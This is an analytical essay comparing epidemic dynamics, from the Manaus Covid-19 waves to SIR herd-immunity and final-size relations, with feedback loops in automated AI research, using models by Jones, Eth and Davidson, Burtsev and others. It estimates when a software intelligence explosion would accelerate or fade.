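Manaus, a city of more than two million people in the Brazilian Amazon, seemed to be the exception. Its epidemic peaked in early May 2020, when deaths were 4.5 times the normal number. Cases then fell and stayed fairly low for months, although the authorities had relaxed restrictions.

Buss, Prete and colleagues (2020), in *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*, measured depletion in Manaus by testing monthly samples of donated blood for antibodies. After adjusting for the accuracy of the test and the donors' age and sex, they found antibodies in 4.8 per cent of people in April and 52.5 per cent in June. The share of donors testing positive then fell to 25.8 per cent by October, because antibodies fade. Correcting for this, they estimated that 66 per cent of the city had caught the virus by July and 76 per cent by October, with an uncertainty range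 of 67 to 98 per cent for October.

The correction for fading antibodies was the weak point. Buss and colleagues estimated the rate of fading by assuming there were few new infections in July and August. That is close to assuming that the epidemic was nearly over, which was part of what they wanted to find out.

Even the lowest estimate for Manaus is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 10 to 20 per cent. In the gamma model with an R0 of 3, a threshold of 20 per cent implies that only about 33 per cent of people are ever infected, even if nobody takes precautions. By July, at least 44 per cent of people in Manaus had been infected, despite some precautions. But the total was also below the 89 to 94 per cent that Buss and colleagues expected in a uniform, unprotected population with an R0 of 2.5 to 3.

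They concluded that growing immunity had probably worked together with restrictions and social distancing to cause the decline. Re had fallen below one in late April, when between 5 and 46 per cent of people had caught the virus. The restrictions had begun in mid- to late March.

In January 2021 the hospitals in Manaus filled again. Sabino, Buss and colleagues (2021), in *Resurgence of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, despite high seroprevalence*, counted 3,431 Covid-19 admissions in the first 19 days of January, up from 552 in the same days of December. They offered four explanations, which could all be partly true: the first wave had infected fewer people than estimated, immunity had waned, a new variant could infect recovered people, or a new variant spread more easily. They doubted that changed behaviour caused the resurgence, because people had been moving around the city less since mid-November.

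The variant, later named Gamma, was a strongly suspected cause of the resurgence. It was in none of 26 virus samples collected in Manaus between March and November, and in 13 of 31 collected in December. It could have restarted the epidemic by spreading more easily and reinfecting some immune people. For example, if 75 per cent of people are immune and R0 is 3, Re is 0.75 and cases decline. If a new variant has an R0 of 4.5 and can also infect a quarter of the immune, 44 per cent of the population is susceptible to it and its Re is about 2.

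In *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology*, Prete, Buss and colleagues (2022) re-estimated the size of the first wave by testing 97,950 blood donations from eight Brazilian cities. They measured how fast antibodies faded in repeat donors, so they no longer had to assume that few people were infected in July and August. They still found that 75 per cent of people in Manaus had been infected by December 2020, compared with 19 per cent in Curitiba, in southern Brazil. This supports the view that Gamma spread despite high immunity because it was more transmissible and could partly evade that immunity.

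Other models conflict with the estimate that 75 per cent of people had caught the virus by December. Wei, Musa and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting of SARS-CoV-2*, could reproduce both waves with 30 per cent of people infected in the first and 40 per cent in the second. *Attack rate and the price of SARS-CoV-2 herd immunity in Brazil* puts the total at 77 per cent in May 2021, after both waves. If 75 per cent had been infected by December, that total leaves little room for a second wave unless many people caught the virus twice. There is little direct evidence on how common reinfection was. Wei and colleagues cite a study of 238 repeat blood donors, of whom between 8 and 33 had probably been infected twice.

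Hospital admissions also exaggerate the size of the second wave. Alexander, Dye and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection over two epidemic waves in Manaus, Brazil*, tracked antibody changes in 6,734 donors and estimated that an infection was about 4.1 times as likely to lead to admission at the peak of the second wave as at the peak of the first. Much of what looked like a failure of immunity may therefore have been a rise in severity.

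### Finding the cause of a slowdown

Epidemiologists could narrow down the causes in Manaus only because they had measurements besides the case curve. Blood tests let them estimate how many people had already caught the virus, phone data showed how much people moved around, and genetic sequencing detected the new variant. Even so, estimates of the share of people infected in the first wave range from 30 to 75 per cent.

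The cause of a slowdown in AI research would be hard to identify for the same reason. Progress could slow because the remaining ideas are harder or because laboratories have fewer chips available for experiments, just as cases can fall because fewer people remain susceptible or because people meet less often. A graph of progress looks the same either way, so attributing the slowdown to harder ideas requires a separate record of research effort.

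Estimating how many ideas are left is even harder. A herd immunity threshold inferred from the first months of Covid-19 was probably several times too low for Manaus. The estimate depended on how much susceptibility varied between people, which barely affects the early part of the epidemic curve. Epidemiologists could later test people's blood, but researchers can't randomly sample ideas that nobody has had yet.

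## When harder research ends the feedback and when it does not

We don't know how many AI research ideas remain, but we can work out how a feedback loop would behave if they got harder to find in different ways. Economists usually assume that research gets harder at a steady rate, which would never stop a loop that is already running. A rising rate would stop it, and in one simple case the loop would then follow the same equations as an epidemic.

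### Hardening at a steady rate

The standard equation comes from Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and modified one of the models to fit it. Cunningham and colleagues apply the resulting equation to AI:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

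Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.7, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work, they make only 62 per cent more. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

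(dA/dt)/A = L^λ · A^(−β)

The left-hand side is now the speed of research, measured as proportional progress per year. If β were zero, the same team would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. With a β of 0.8, each doubling of efficiency cuts that percentage by 43 per cent. A team of fixed size that needs 12 months for its first doubling needs 21 months for the next and 36 for the one after. Human researchers can keep up a steady pace only if their number grows. If research effort grows by 10 per cent a year and λ is 1, growth in efficiency settles at about 12.5 per cent a year.

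AI changes this if it does the research itself. On a fixed stock of chips, AI systems that are twice as efficient can do twice as much research, so L grows in step with A and the speed of research becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It helps to measure progress by x = ln A, so that equal steps in x are equal proportional improvements. A small step in x speeds up research in proportion to λ, because the AI researchers have improved, and slows it in proportion to β, because the remaining ideas are harder. The gain is therefore λ, the hardening rate is β, and the research reproduction number is

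R_AI = λ/β

This formula does not contain A, so R_AI stays the same after any number of doublings. If R_AI starts above one, it stays above one even though ideas keep getting harder.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, R_AI is 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research and cuts its productivity by 43 per cent, so progress becomes 15 per cent faster. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. After ten doublings, a unit of research effort brings only 1/256 as much proportional progress as at the start, but the AI systems are doing 1,024 times as much research, so progress is four times as fast. A large fall in research productivity therefore does not by itself show that the field is exhausted.

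With β = 1.25 instead, R_AI is 0.8 and each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last. If research gets harder steadily, the two exponents determine from the start whether doublings speed up or slow down.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call the same ratio r, the returns to research. They define it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They count software as having doubled when it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would, so L grows in step with A by definition. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling again takes a month, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

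If r were exactly one, progress would continue at a constant exponential pace. That would be a strange coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggested that people might bring it about on purpose, and compared this to Covid-19. Many countries tightened restrictions when cases rose and dropped them when cases fell, which kept the reproduction number near one for long periods. Governments might similarly slow AI research when progress seems too fast and let it run when progress seems too slow.

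### Why a steady rate is the usual assumption

Eth and Davidson accept that research can't keep getting harder at a steady rate forever. Eventually r must fall to zero, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of those is the best. They assume a constant r because they think it describes the range before software gets close to that limit.

One of their reasons is theoretical. Suppose a field has many separate problems whose difficulty varies over many orders of magnitude. For example, 30 ideas might each take between 1 and 10 months of work, another 30 between 10 and 100 months, another 30 between 100 and 1,000, and so on. If researchers take the easy ones first, each tenfold increase in cumulative work yields 30 more ideas. If each idea makes AI systems 10 per cent more efficient, 30 ideas make them 17 times as efficient. This corresponds to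 an r of 1.24, which stays the same even as the ideas get much harder.

The value of r stays the same only because each class of difficulty contains as many ideas as the one before. If the next class held 24 ideas, r would drop to 0.99, and if the one after that held 18, it would drop to 0.75. The acceleration would then end without any warning sign in the earlier record. So assuming that research gets harder at a steady rate means assuming how many undiscovered ideas the harder classes contain.

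Eth and Davidson also offer some evidence. The costs of transistors and solar panels have fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, in some cases for decades. Over the long run, economy-wide research effort and income per person have both grown exponentially, with income growing more slowly. The efficiency of AI systems and the number of AI researchers have also both grown roughly exponentially. The first pattern concerns production more than research, and all three describe ranges already observed.

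They acknowledge that most of their support is "speculative or indirect", that the pattern may turn out to be an artefact, and that a mistake here could reverse their conclusions. They still think a constant r is more plausible than the main alternatives. They also argue that the limit is unlikely to lie just above the first AI systems that can replace human researchers, since there is no reason to think that people are near the highest possible intelligence.

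### A frontier that comes closer

In Burtsev's model, the rate at which research gets harder can change along the way. Capability x is an average, on a logarithmic scale, of how much more cheaply AI systems can do a fixed set of tasks. Progress in x depends on a baseline rate of research, the difficulty of the remaining improvements, and the feedback from AI into research.

The feedback depends on three quantities. The potential gain, a, is the proportional rise in research speed that a small step in capability would bring if laboratories could use everything the better AI produced. The surviving share, χ, is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system. The actual gain is therefore g = χ·a. The delay, τ, is the time between an improvement and when it starts to help researchers.

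For the difficulty, Burtsev uses a frontier at a fixed distance. If x is 0 today and 1 at the limit of what the current approach to AI allows, the productivity of research, apart from the feedback, is proportional to

f(x) = (1 − x)^m

The exponent m sets how sharply research hardens. If m is 2, research halfway to the limit is a quarter as productive as at the start, and nine tenths of the way it is a hundredth as productive. The hardening rate is the proportional fall in f for a small step in x, which is m/(1 − x). With m = 2, it is 2 at the start, 4 halfway, and 20 nine tenths of the way. Dividing the gain by it gives

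R_AI = g·(1 − x)/m

If the gain g stays constant, R_AI falls linearly to zero as the headroom runs out, so it eventually drops below one however large g is. The effective reproduction number of an epidemic, R0·s, likewise falls linearly to zero as the susceptible share s runs out.

### What happens to a lead

Burtsev derives R_AI by asking what becomes of a small lead. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Its next steps are harder than they would have been without the discovery, so it moves a little more slowly and the lead shrinks. But it also has better AI researchers, who add to the lead. With no delay, the lead ξ changes according to

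dξ/dt = v·σ·(R_AI − 1)·ξ

where v is the current speed of progress and σ is the hardening rate. The corresponding equation for an epidemic is di/dt = γ·(Re − 1)·i. In this model, hardening erodes a lead in the way that recovery removes infected people.

The delay does not change whether R_AI is above one, but it limits how fast a lead can grow. When research is very fast, the lead multiplies by R_AI once per delay. With an R_AI of 2 and a delay of six months, the lead can at most double every six months, however much the laboratory spends. A disease with a fixed generation time spreads the same way.

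Extra money and chips raise v, which speeds up both the growth of a lead and its erosion. In the model this leaves R_AI unchanged, so a better-resourced research programme uses up the same headroom sooner. In practice R_AI may change if the extra chips also let laboratories test more of the ideas that AI systems produce, since that would raise χ.

A laboratory whose own reproduction number is below one can still be part of a group whose combined number is above one. Suppose two laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.7, and each turns the other's improvements into its own gains at a rate of 0.4. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev gives an example in which three research groups, each below one by itself, copy each other readily and go from broadly human-level to far superhuman AI in 2.8 years. In an example with more secretive laboratories, this takes 6.1 years, even though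 they put in 25 per cent more research effort.

### Burtsev's scenarios

The main scenarios involve a single research process and differ only in the potential gain a. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI, which can do a broad range of important tasks competently) halfway to the frontier and artificial superintelligence (ASI, which is much better at them) 80 per cent of the way. The exponent m is 2, the delay is six months, and the surviving share starts at a half and rises towards one as capability improves.

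| Potential gain a | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

These years are not predictions. The 24-year baseline comes from surveys in which researchers expected AGI around 2050. Burtsev calls the parameters illustrative because no direct measurement determines the gain, the exponent m or how fast the surviving share rises. The positions of AGI and ASI are also assumptions.

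The row for a = 3 is the most surprising. R_AI is above one only between 11 and 30 per cent of the way to the frontier, and it never exceeds 1.06. Feedback still brings AGI forward by 11 years and shortens the wait from AGI to ASI from 72 years to 12, although an epidemic with such a reproduction number would hardly be noticeable. How long R_AI stays near one matters more here than whether it crosses one, because near one the gain roughly cancels the hardening, and research keeps its speed when it would otherwise have slowed down a lot. By the time it reaches ASI, research in this scenario is about nine times as fast as it would have been without feedback, leaving the delay aside.

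Burtsev describes the frontier as the limit of one research paradigm, which a new architecture or training method could move outwards. Suppose a process with g = 6 and m = 2 has covered two thirds of the distance to the limit, so that R_AI has fallen to one. If a breakthrough then moves the limit from 1 to 1.5, R_AI jumps to 2.5 and research immediately becomes 2.8 times as fast. A series of such breakthroughs would produce a series of accelerations, each ending as its own headroom ran out. An average over the whole series might well show steady hardening, because each breakthrough would replace headroom that had been used up.

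### The same equation as an epidemic

The finite frontier matches the SIR model exactly if there is no delay, the gain g is constant and the baseline rate of research does not change. The calculation that follows is not Burtsev's, though it uses that model. The speed of research relative to its starting value is

v/v0 = (1 − x)^m · exp(g·x)

where the first factor is the hardening and the second is the feedback. Write R for the reproduction number at the start, R_AI(0) = g/m. Taking logarithms and dividing by g gives

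ln(v/v0)/g = x + ln(1 − x)/R

In the SIR model, the infected share is i = 1 − s + ln(s)/R0. If x is the share of people who have caught the disease, 1 − s, then i = x + ln(1 − x)/R0, which is the same expression. So the logarithm of the speed-up equals g times the infected share in an epidemic with the same reproduction number and depletion.

The landmarks of the epidemic carry over. Research is fastest when R_AI reaches one, at x = 1 − 1/R, which is the formula for the herd-immunity threshold. It is back at its starting speed when the logarithm is zero, which happens when

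x = 1 − exp(−R·x)

This is the final-size relation.

For g = 6 and m = 2, R is 3. Research speeds up until it has used 67 per cent of the headroom. At the corresponding point in an epidemic with an R0 of 3, 30 per cent of the population is infected. Research is then about six times as fast as at the start, since exp(6 × 0.30) ≈ 6. It returns to its starting speed after using 94 per cent of the headroom, which is also the share of the population that the epidemic eventually infects.

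| Gain g (with m = 2) | R_AI at the start | Headroom used at peak speed | Peak speed, relative to the start | Headroom used when speed is back at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 33% | 1.2 times | 58% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.8 times | 80% |
| 6 | 3 | 67% | 6.1 times | 94% |
| 15 | 7.5 | 87% | 7,900 times | 99.9% |

The reproduction number R determines when research peaks but not how high the peak is. With g = 3 and m = 1, R is also 3 and the peak also comes at 67 per cent of the distance to the frontier, but research is then only 2.5 times as fast as at the start. With g = 30 and m = 10, it is about 8,200 times as fast. The height depends on g because g is the total gain over the distance to the frontier. If doubling efficiency doubles research, a g of 6 means that efficiency can still improve about 400-fold, somewhat less than the 700-fold improvement since GPT-2. With R at 3, research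 would peak after a 55-fold improvement.

The match also reproduces epidemic overshoot. At the peak, R_AI is one and every further step slows research, but research is moving at six times its original speed, so it covers another 27 per cent of the headroom before slowing to that original speed. A laboratory that detected the peak would still have most of the absolute efficiency gains ahead of it, as efficiency would rise from 55 to about 280 times its starting value.

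The match covers how speed depends on depletion, not timing. On the baseline of 24 years to the halfway point, the process with g = 6 reaches its top speed after 6.2 years and returns to its starting speed 1.9 years later. Getting from 94 to 99 per cent of the headroom then takes almost another six years. Research in this model keeps slowing but never stops, unlike an epidemic, which ends with some people still uninfected.

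Delay and a rising surviving share also break the exact match. With full gain and no delay, research at g = 6 would reach the halfway point in 5.5 years and the 80 per cent point in 6.8. In Burtsev's scenario with a = 6, reaching the same points takes 8.4 and 11.1 years, because only half of the gain survives at first and it takes six months to feed back into research. The reproduction number still drops below one at 67 per cent, since nearly all of the gain survives by then.

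### Growth spurts

A loop can also run down without any overall shortage of ideas, as in the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In one of their examples, training has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one of them. The computing costs of the two parts add up, so

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

where A1 is the efficiency of the part that AI can't improve and A2 is the efficiency of the part that it can. A 1 per cent improvement in A2 improves the whole by p per cent, where p is the share of the total cost that the improvable part still takes up. As that part gets cheaper, p shrinks, and so does the benefit of making it cheaper still.

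This hits the feedback harder than one might expect. Take the exponents from the first example, λ = 1 and β = 0.8, and apply them to the improvable part. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive then gives

R_AI = p/(1.8 − p)

If AI can improve everything, p is 1 and R_AI is 1.25, as before. If AI can improve only nine-tenths of the computing cost, p is 0.9 and R_AI is exactly 1, so the process never accelerates.

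Now suppose that the improvable part uses 99 per cent of the computing power at the start, so that R_AI is 1.22. Out of every 100 units, 99 go to the improvable part and 1 to the other. When AI has cut the 99 to 9, the total is 10 and the improvable part accounts for 90 per cent of it. The acceleration ends there, after a tenfold improvement, although up to another tenfold improvement is still available. Ideas for the improvable part have been getting harder to find at the same steady rate throughout, but each one now reduces the total by a smaller proportion.

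Someone measuring overall efficiency would see hardening speed up, much as with a finite frontier, but here the process could restart without a new source of ideas. If AI systems learned to improve the other part as well, p would return to 1 and the reproduction number to 1.25.

An acceleration will also be short if it comes mainly from improving routines with low ceilings, such as the chip kernel, which can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in running existing models more efficiently, and less with new model architectures, which take many more resources to test. They also note that AI systems working alone may soon hit diminishing returns on optimisation problems, the idea behind an "apple-picking" model of research.

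If early gains come mostly from work that is easy to check, a strong acceleration in the next year or two would be weak evidence of how long it could last. Knowing which kinds of algorithm produced the gains would help, and Cunningham and colleagues recommend recording this.

### Whether hardening itself speeds up

A constant r, a finite frontier and a growth spurt can all produce an early acceleration. We can see how long they would look alike by comparing two processes that both start with an R_AI of 3. In one, research gets harder at a steady rate, with λ = 1 and β = 1/3. The other has a finite frontier with g = 6 and m = 2, which allows about a 400-fold improvement. In both, doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research.

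| Efficiency, relative to the start | Steady: fall in research productivity over the last doubling | Steady: speed of research | Finite: fall in research productivity over the last doubling | Finite: speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 21% | 1.6 | 22% | 1.6 |
| 4 times | 21% | 2.5 | 24% | 2.4 |
| 8 times | 21% | 4.0 | 28% | 3.4 |
| 16 times | 21% | 6.3 | 32% | 4.6 |
| 32 times | 21% | 10 | 38% | 5.7 |
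| 64 times | 21% | 16 | 47% | 6.0 |
| 128 times | 21% | 25 | 61% | 4.7 |
| 256 times | 21% | 40 | 84% | 1.5 |

For the first two doublings, no realistic measurement could distinguish the two processes. By the fifth, one is nearly twice as fast as the other. The finite process starts to slow when the fall in productivity passes 50 per cent, because the extra research by AI systems can no longer offset it.

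Whether the fall in research productivity grows with each doubling is therefore a better guide to whether the feedback will end than the size of the fall. A field where productivity drops by 40 per cent with every doubling can accelerate indefinitely if AI systems do twice as much research each time. A field where it drops by 22 per cent, then 24, then 28 is heading for a peak in its rate of progress, even though its productivity is still falling more slowly than the first field's.

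The conventional test, which compares past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort, can fail to show that r has fallen below 1. In the finite process above, averaging over the first six doublings gives an r of about 1.8, although the current value has already fallen to 0.92. Cunningham and colleagues show that the ratio of the two growth rates equals r when efficiency grows at a steady pace, and they list measuring r under other conditions as future work.

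We can't tell from the speed of progress either, because the gain may change along with the hardening. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A rising gain could hide a rising hardening rate for some time.

Separating the gain from the hardening requires holding the researchers fixed. One could have the same AI system improve at least three training methods, from old to recent, with the same budget for each, and compare the percentage improvements. If the improvements shrink by the same proportion for every doubling of efficiency between methods, hardening is steady. If they shrink by a larger proportion with each doubling, hardening is speeding up. Two methods would give only one rate of hardening, which isn't enough to tell whether the rate is changing.

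## Two differences between discoveries and infections

An epidemic with an R0 of 1.5 dies out after infecting 58 per cent of the population. Research that starts with an R_AI of 1.5 and has a finite frontier follows the same curve until it has used 58 per cent of its headroom, but at that point it is still moving as fast as it was at the start.

### Slowing down without stopping

In the SIR model, only currently infected people can cause new cases, and all of them recover. Once the last one recovers, the epidemic ends, however many people are still susceptible. A better training method, by contrast, helps researchers look for the next one for as long as they use it.

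People and chips would also keep producing improvements without help from AI. In Burtsev's model with m = 2 and no feedback, progress after t years is x = rt/(1 + rt), where r is the baseline rate of research. If r is 1/24 a year, research covers half the distance to the frontier in 24 years and nine tenths in 216. It continues to advance after that but never reaches the frontier.

| R_AI at the start | Epidemic with the same R0: share ever infected | Research: years to use 50% of headroom | Years to use 90% | Years to use 99% |
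|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | 24 | 216 | 2,376 |
| 0.5 | almost none | 17.8 | 105 | 920 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 10.5 | 29 | 145 |
| 3 | 94% | 5.5 | 7.5 | 14 |

These times follow from Burtsev's equation with a constant gain and no delay, and are not among Burtsev's own scenarios. All four processes approach the same frontier. Getting from 90 to 99 per cent of it takes about six years if R_AI starts at 3, and more than two thousand years if there is no feedback. When R_AI falls below one, research therefore starts to slow down, but as Burtsev points out, the earlier gains are not undone.

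MERS is a closer match than influenza here because people keep catching it from camels, so cases never stop for good. Baseline research corresponds to the camels. If people caught a disease from animals at a constant rate and were then immune for life, everyone in a closed population would eventually have had it.

### Could anything play the part of recovery?

Methods usually go out of date because researchers have found better ones for the same job. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, cites work on American patents by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that more than 80 per cent of all technologies ever developed are still used in new patents. Some of those uses may be minor, but they suggest that useful knowledge rarely disappears.

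Suppose the help from AI wore off anyway. In the process that starts with an R_AI of 3, by the time 94 per cent of the headroom is gone, feedback makes research about 280 times as fast as it would be without it, which is just enough to offset the extra difficulty. If the feedback disappeared, research would drop to 1/280 of its starting speed, and people would need about 400 years to use half of the remaining headroom. This would not be a true final size, because research would continue, but it would look like one within a human lifetime. However, AI systems would have to become useless to researchers while staying as capable as before, which is hard to imagine.

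Money is a better candidate, because funders can withdraw it. In Burtsev's model, funding changes the speed of research but not R_AI. Suppose R_AI starts at 1.5 and funders stop paying entirely once research has slowed enough. If they stop when research is back at its starting speed, 42 per cent of the headroom stays unused, as in the epidemic. If they wait until it falls to half its starting speed, 22 per cent stays unused, and if they wait until it falls to a tenth, 8 per cent does. So research can have a true final size, but it depends on when funders stop paying as well as on R_AI.

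Research could also die out without anyone deciding to end it, if each year's budget were proportional to the previous year's progress. Funding would then come only from recent progress, just as infected people come only from recent infections. Once each year's progress funded at most 80 per cent as much progress the next year, total future progress would be at most four times the current year's. Real laboratories are less fragile because they also earn money from their existing systems.

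Research that stops for lack of money can start again. At the end of an epidemic with an R0 of 1.5, Re is about 0.63, so a newly arrived case causes only a few others. But research that stopped at the same level of depletion could resume at its old speed when the money returned, because the methods and the unfound ideas would still be there.

### Discoveries that make others possible

Each infection removes one person from the susceptible population and adds nobody to it. A discovery also removes one idea from the pool of undiscovered ideas, but it can make others possible. Jones's example is Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Nobody could have invented it before those existed.

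Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of economic growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones. An agricultural research station similarly crosses existing plant varieties to get new ones, which can then be used in further crosses.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a worked example of such a process. A field starts with 100 ideas and tests every pair. If one pair in a hundred gives a useful new idea, the field has 149 ideas after the first round, and it then tests all the untried pairs. The later rows of the table follow from the same rule.

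| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Useful new ideas | New ideas for each one found in the round before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 16,950 | 12.7 |

The last column is in effect a reproduction number, and it rises because a new idea can pair with every idea already in the stock. If 1 per cent of pairs work, an idea that joins a stock of 50 leads to 0.5 further ideas on average, and one that joins a stock of 300 leads to 3. Susceptible people run out during an epidemic, but here the supply of untested pairs grows faster than the field tests them. The explosion would be hard to predict from the early rounds, which look like ordinary exponential growth.

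Burtsev's frontier can also move outwards, either gradually or in a jump after a breakthrough. Recombination would move it a little with every discovery. If each step forward pushed the frontier out by half a step, research could go twice as far before it ran out of headroom. At nine tenths of a step, it could go ten times as far, and at a whole step, it would never run out.

But new ideas may be harder to reach than the ones that led to them. A supply that grows only by adding very hard ideas would not keep research going for long. In Eth and Davidson's example, the returns to research stay constant only if each harder class contains as many ideas as the one before. Recombination might fill the harder classes, but the pair example doesn't show this, because every pair in it takes the same effort to test and has the same chance of working.

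### Testing the combinations

Weitzman concluded that the ability to process new ideas into usable form ultimately limits growth more than the ability to think of them. Suppose the field in the example can test only 10,000 pairs a round. From the third round on, it finds 100 useful ideas each time. Eight rounds later it has about 1,000 ideas, and that number is growing by 10 per cent a round, down from 48 per cent. More than 400,000 pairs remain untested and more ideas are within reach than ever, but someone who saw only the growth rate could easily conclude that the field was running out of them.

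Most combinations are also bad. Jones recounts that when the economist Paul Romer explained in a seminar how many combinations exist, his fellow economist George Akerlof asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. Jones therefore models how good the best combination is. The ingredients are existing ideas, and each recipe either includes a given ingredient or leaves it out, so there are about a thousand recipes with 10 ingredients, a million with 20 and a billion with 30. Each recipe's productivity is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and people use the best recipe they have found.

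After researchers have tried K recipes, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of recipe quality. Jones compares this to the chance that today is the hottest of the last K days. How much each new record improves on the old one depends on how common exceptionally good recipes are.

In the simple case where productivity is exponentially distributed, the productivity of the best recipe rises with the logarithm of the number of recipes tried. Doubling it requires squaring that number, from a thousand recipes to a million and then to a trillion. Research would get harder at an increasing rate, and growth would fade away. But doubling the number of ingredients also squares the number of possible recipes. If researchers try every combination of their ingredients, they only need to double the number of ingredients to double productivity, so research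 gets harder at a steady rate.

The result changes with the distribution. If productivities follow a bell curve, hardening is still steady, and each doubling of productivity takes four times as many ingredients. With the Gompertz distribution, in which very good recipes are much rarer, each doubling means squaring the number of ingredients, so hardening speeds up even with all the combinations available. With a lognormal distribution, in which very good recipes are more common, growth accelerates. Whether hardening is steady or rising therefore depends on how many excellent ideas remain, which researchers can't know in advance.

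Jones's model also requires researchers to evaluate each combination with very little effort. Going from 10 to 11 ingredients means learning the value of about a thousand more recipes, and going from 30 to 31 means about a billion more. In the basic case, both steps take the same amount of research. This is plausible only if researchers can use what they already know to dismiss nearly all the new recipes without trying them. Even then, income per person keeps growing in the model only because the number of researchers keeps growing too.

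Whether AI systems could sort ideas this well depends on how predictable the results are. Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* distinguishes landscapes where each result is independent of the others from landscapes with a hidden structure. Where results are independent, intelligence doesn't help, and progress depends on the number of tests. Where there is structure, a system that has seen many results can predict distant ones. Cunningham classes protein folding as structured, and plant breeding as independent if breeders simply select the best plants from each crop. AI research probably contains both kinds of problem, but we can't learn their proportions from the comparison with an epidemic.

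Some evidence from whole economies supports recombination. An earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, in which each valuable idea brings a proportional gain, predicts a constant number of valuable new ideas per year. Jones's model predicts that this number grows, because each idea matters less. Counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen a lot, which favours Jones's model, although such counts also rise when people patent and publish more readily. According to Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, the share of American patents that combine technologies in a new way rose from 50 per cent in the 1800s to more than 75 per cent in recent decades.

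### When scientists are the susceptible people

Long before anyone applied epidemic models to self-improving AI, researchers used them to describe how ideas spread among scientists, rather than how easy ideas run out. In 1964 William Goffman, a mathematician at Western Reserve University in Cleveland, and Vaun Newill, a colleague at its medical school, treated ideas as infections. According to *Remembering William Goffman* (Harmon, 2008), a tribute by a former doctoral student, authors are the infected people in this model, their potential readers are susceptible, and books and journals carry the infection between them. Readers who reject an idea are immune. Some people pass an idea on without believing it, like the cook known as Typhoid Mary, who spread typhoid without falling ill. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*,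 say the model describes how scientists from one field take up work in one of its sub-fields.

Goffman tested the approach in 1966 on research into mast cells, a type of immune cell. The physiologist Hans Selye had compiled a full bibliography, from the discovery of the cells in 1877 to 1963. Goffman counted each author as infected until a year after their last paper on the subject. Few papers appeared until the Second World War, and then they multiplied like cases in an epidemic. He projected that the growth would continue well into the future.

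In 1971 Goffman applied the theory to symbolic logic, where publications had peaked in 1907, 1932 and 1957. Each time, success in one area had raised new questions and drawn people into another area. This pattern resembles Burtsev's series of accelerations, each with its own headroom, though three peaks are too few to establish a regular cycle.

In *Epidemics and Rumours*, a reply to Goffman and Newill, the mathematicians Daley and Kendall accepted that the methods of epidemiology work for rumours but warned that even the broad results may differ from what the analogy suggests. In their model, people stop spreading a rumour when they meet someone who already knows it. The final-size relation is then the same as for a disease with an R0 of 2, however fast people talk, so every rumour that takes hold reaches about 80 per cent of a large population. The final size is therefore determined by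 what makes people stop spreading the rumour.

The best-documented test comes from physics. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues studied the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings that organise long calculations in particle physics. They went page by page through the main physics journals of the United States and Japan from 1949 to 1954, and of the Soviet Union from 1952 to 1959, and counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams. They then fitted several epidemic models in which physicists were the susceptible population and new graduate students kept joining it, as newborns do in models of measles.

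| Average estimate of R0 | SIR model with new arrivals | With an incubation period | With incubation and sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 23 | 15 |
| Japan | 17 | 105 | 65 |
| Soviet Union | 6 | 56 | 25 |

The model with sceptics matched the counts best in the United States and Japan, and tied with the incubation model in the Soviet Union. Real sceptics included the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who told a student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions. In the model, sceptics who win over susceptible physicists have the same effect as a vaccination campaign. The incubation period in the other model represented training, since nearly every early user had learned the diagrams in person from someone who already knew them.

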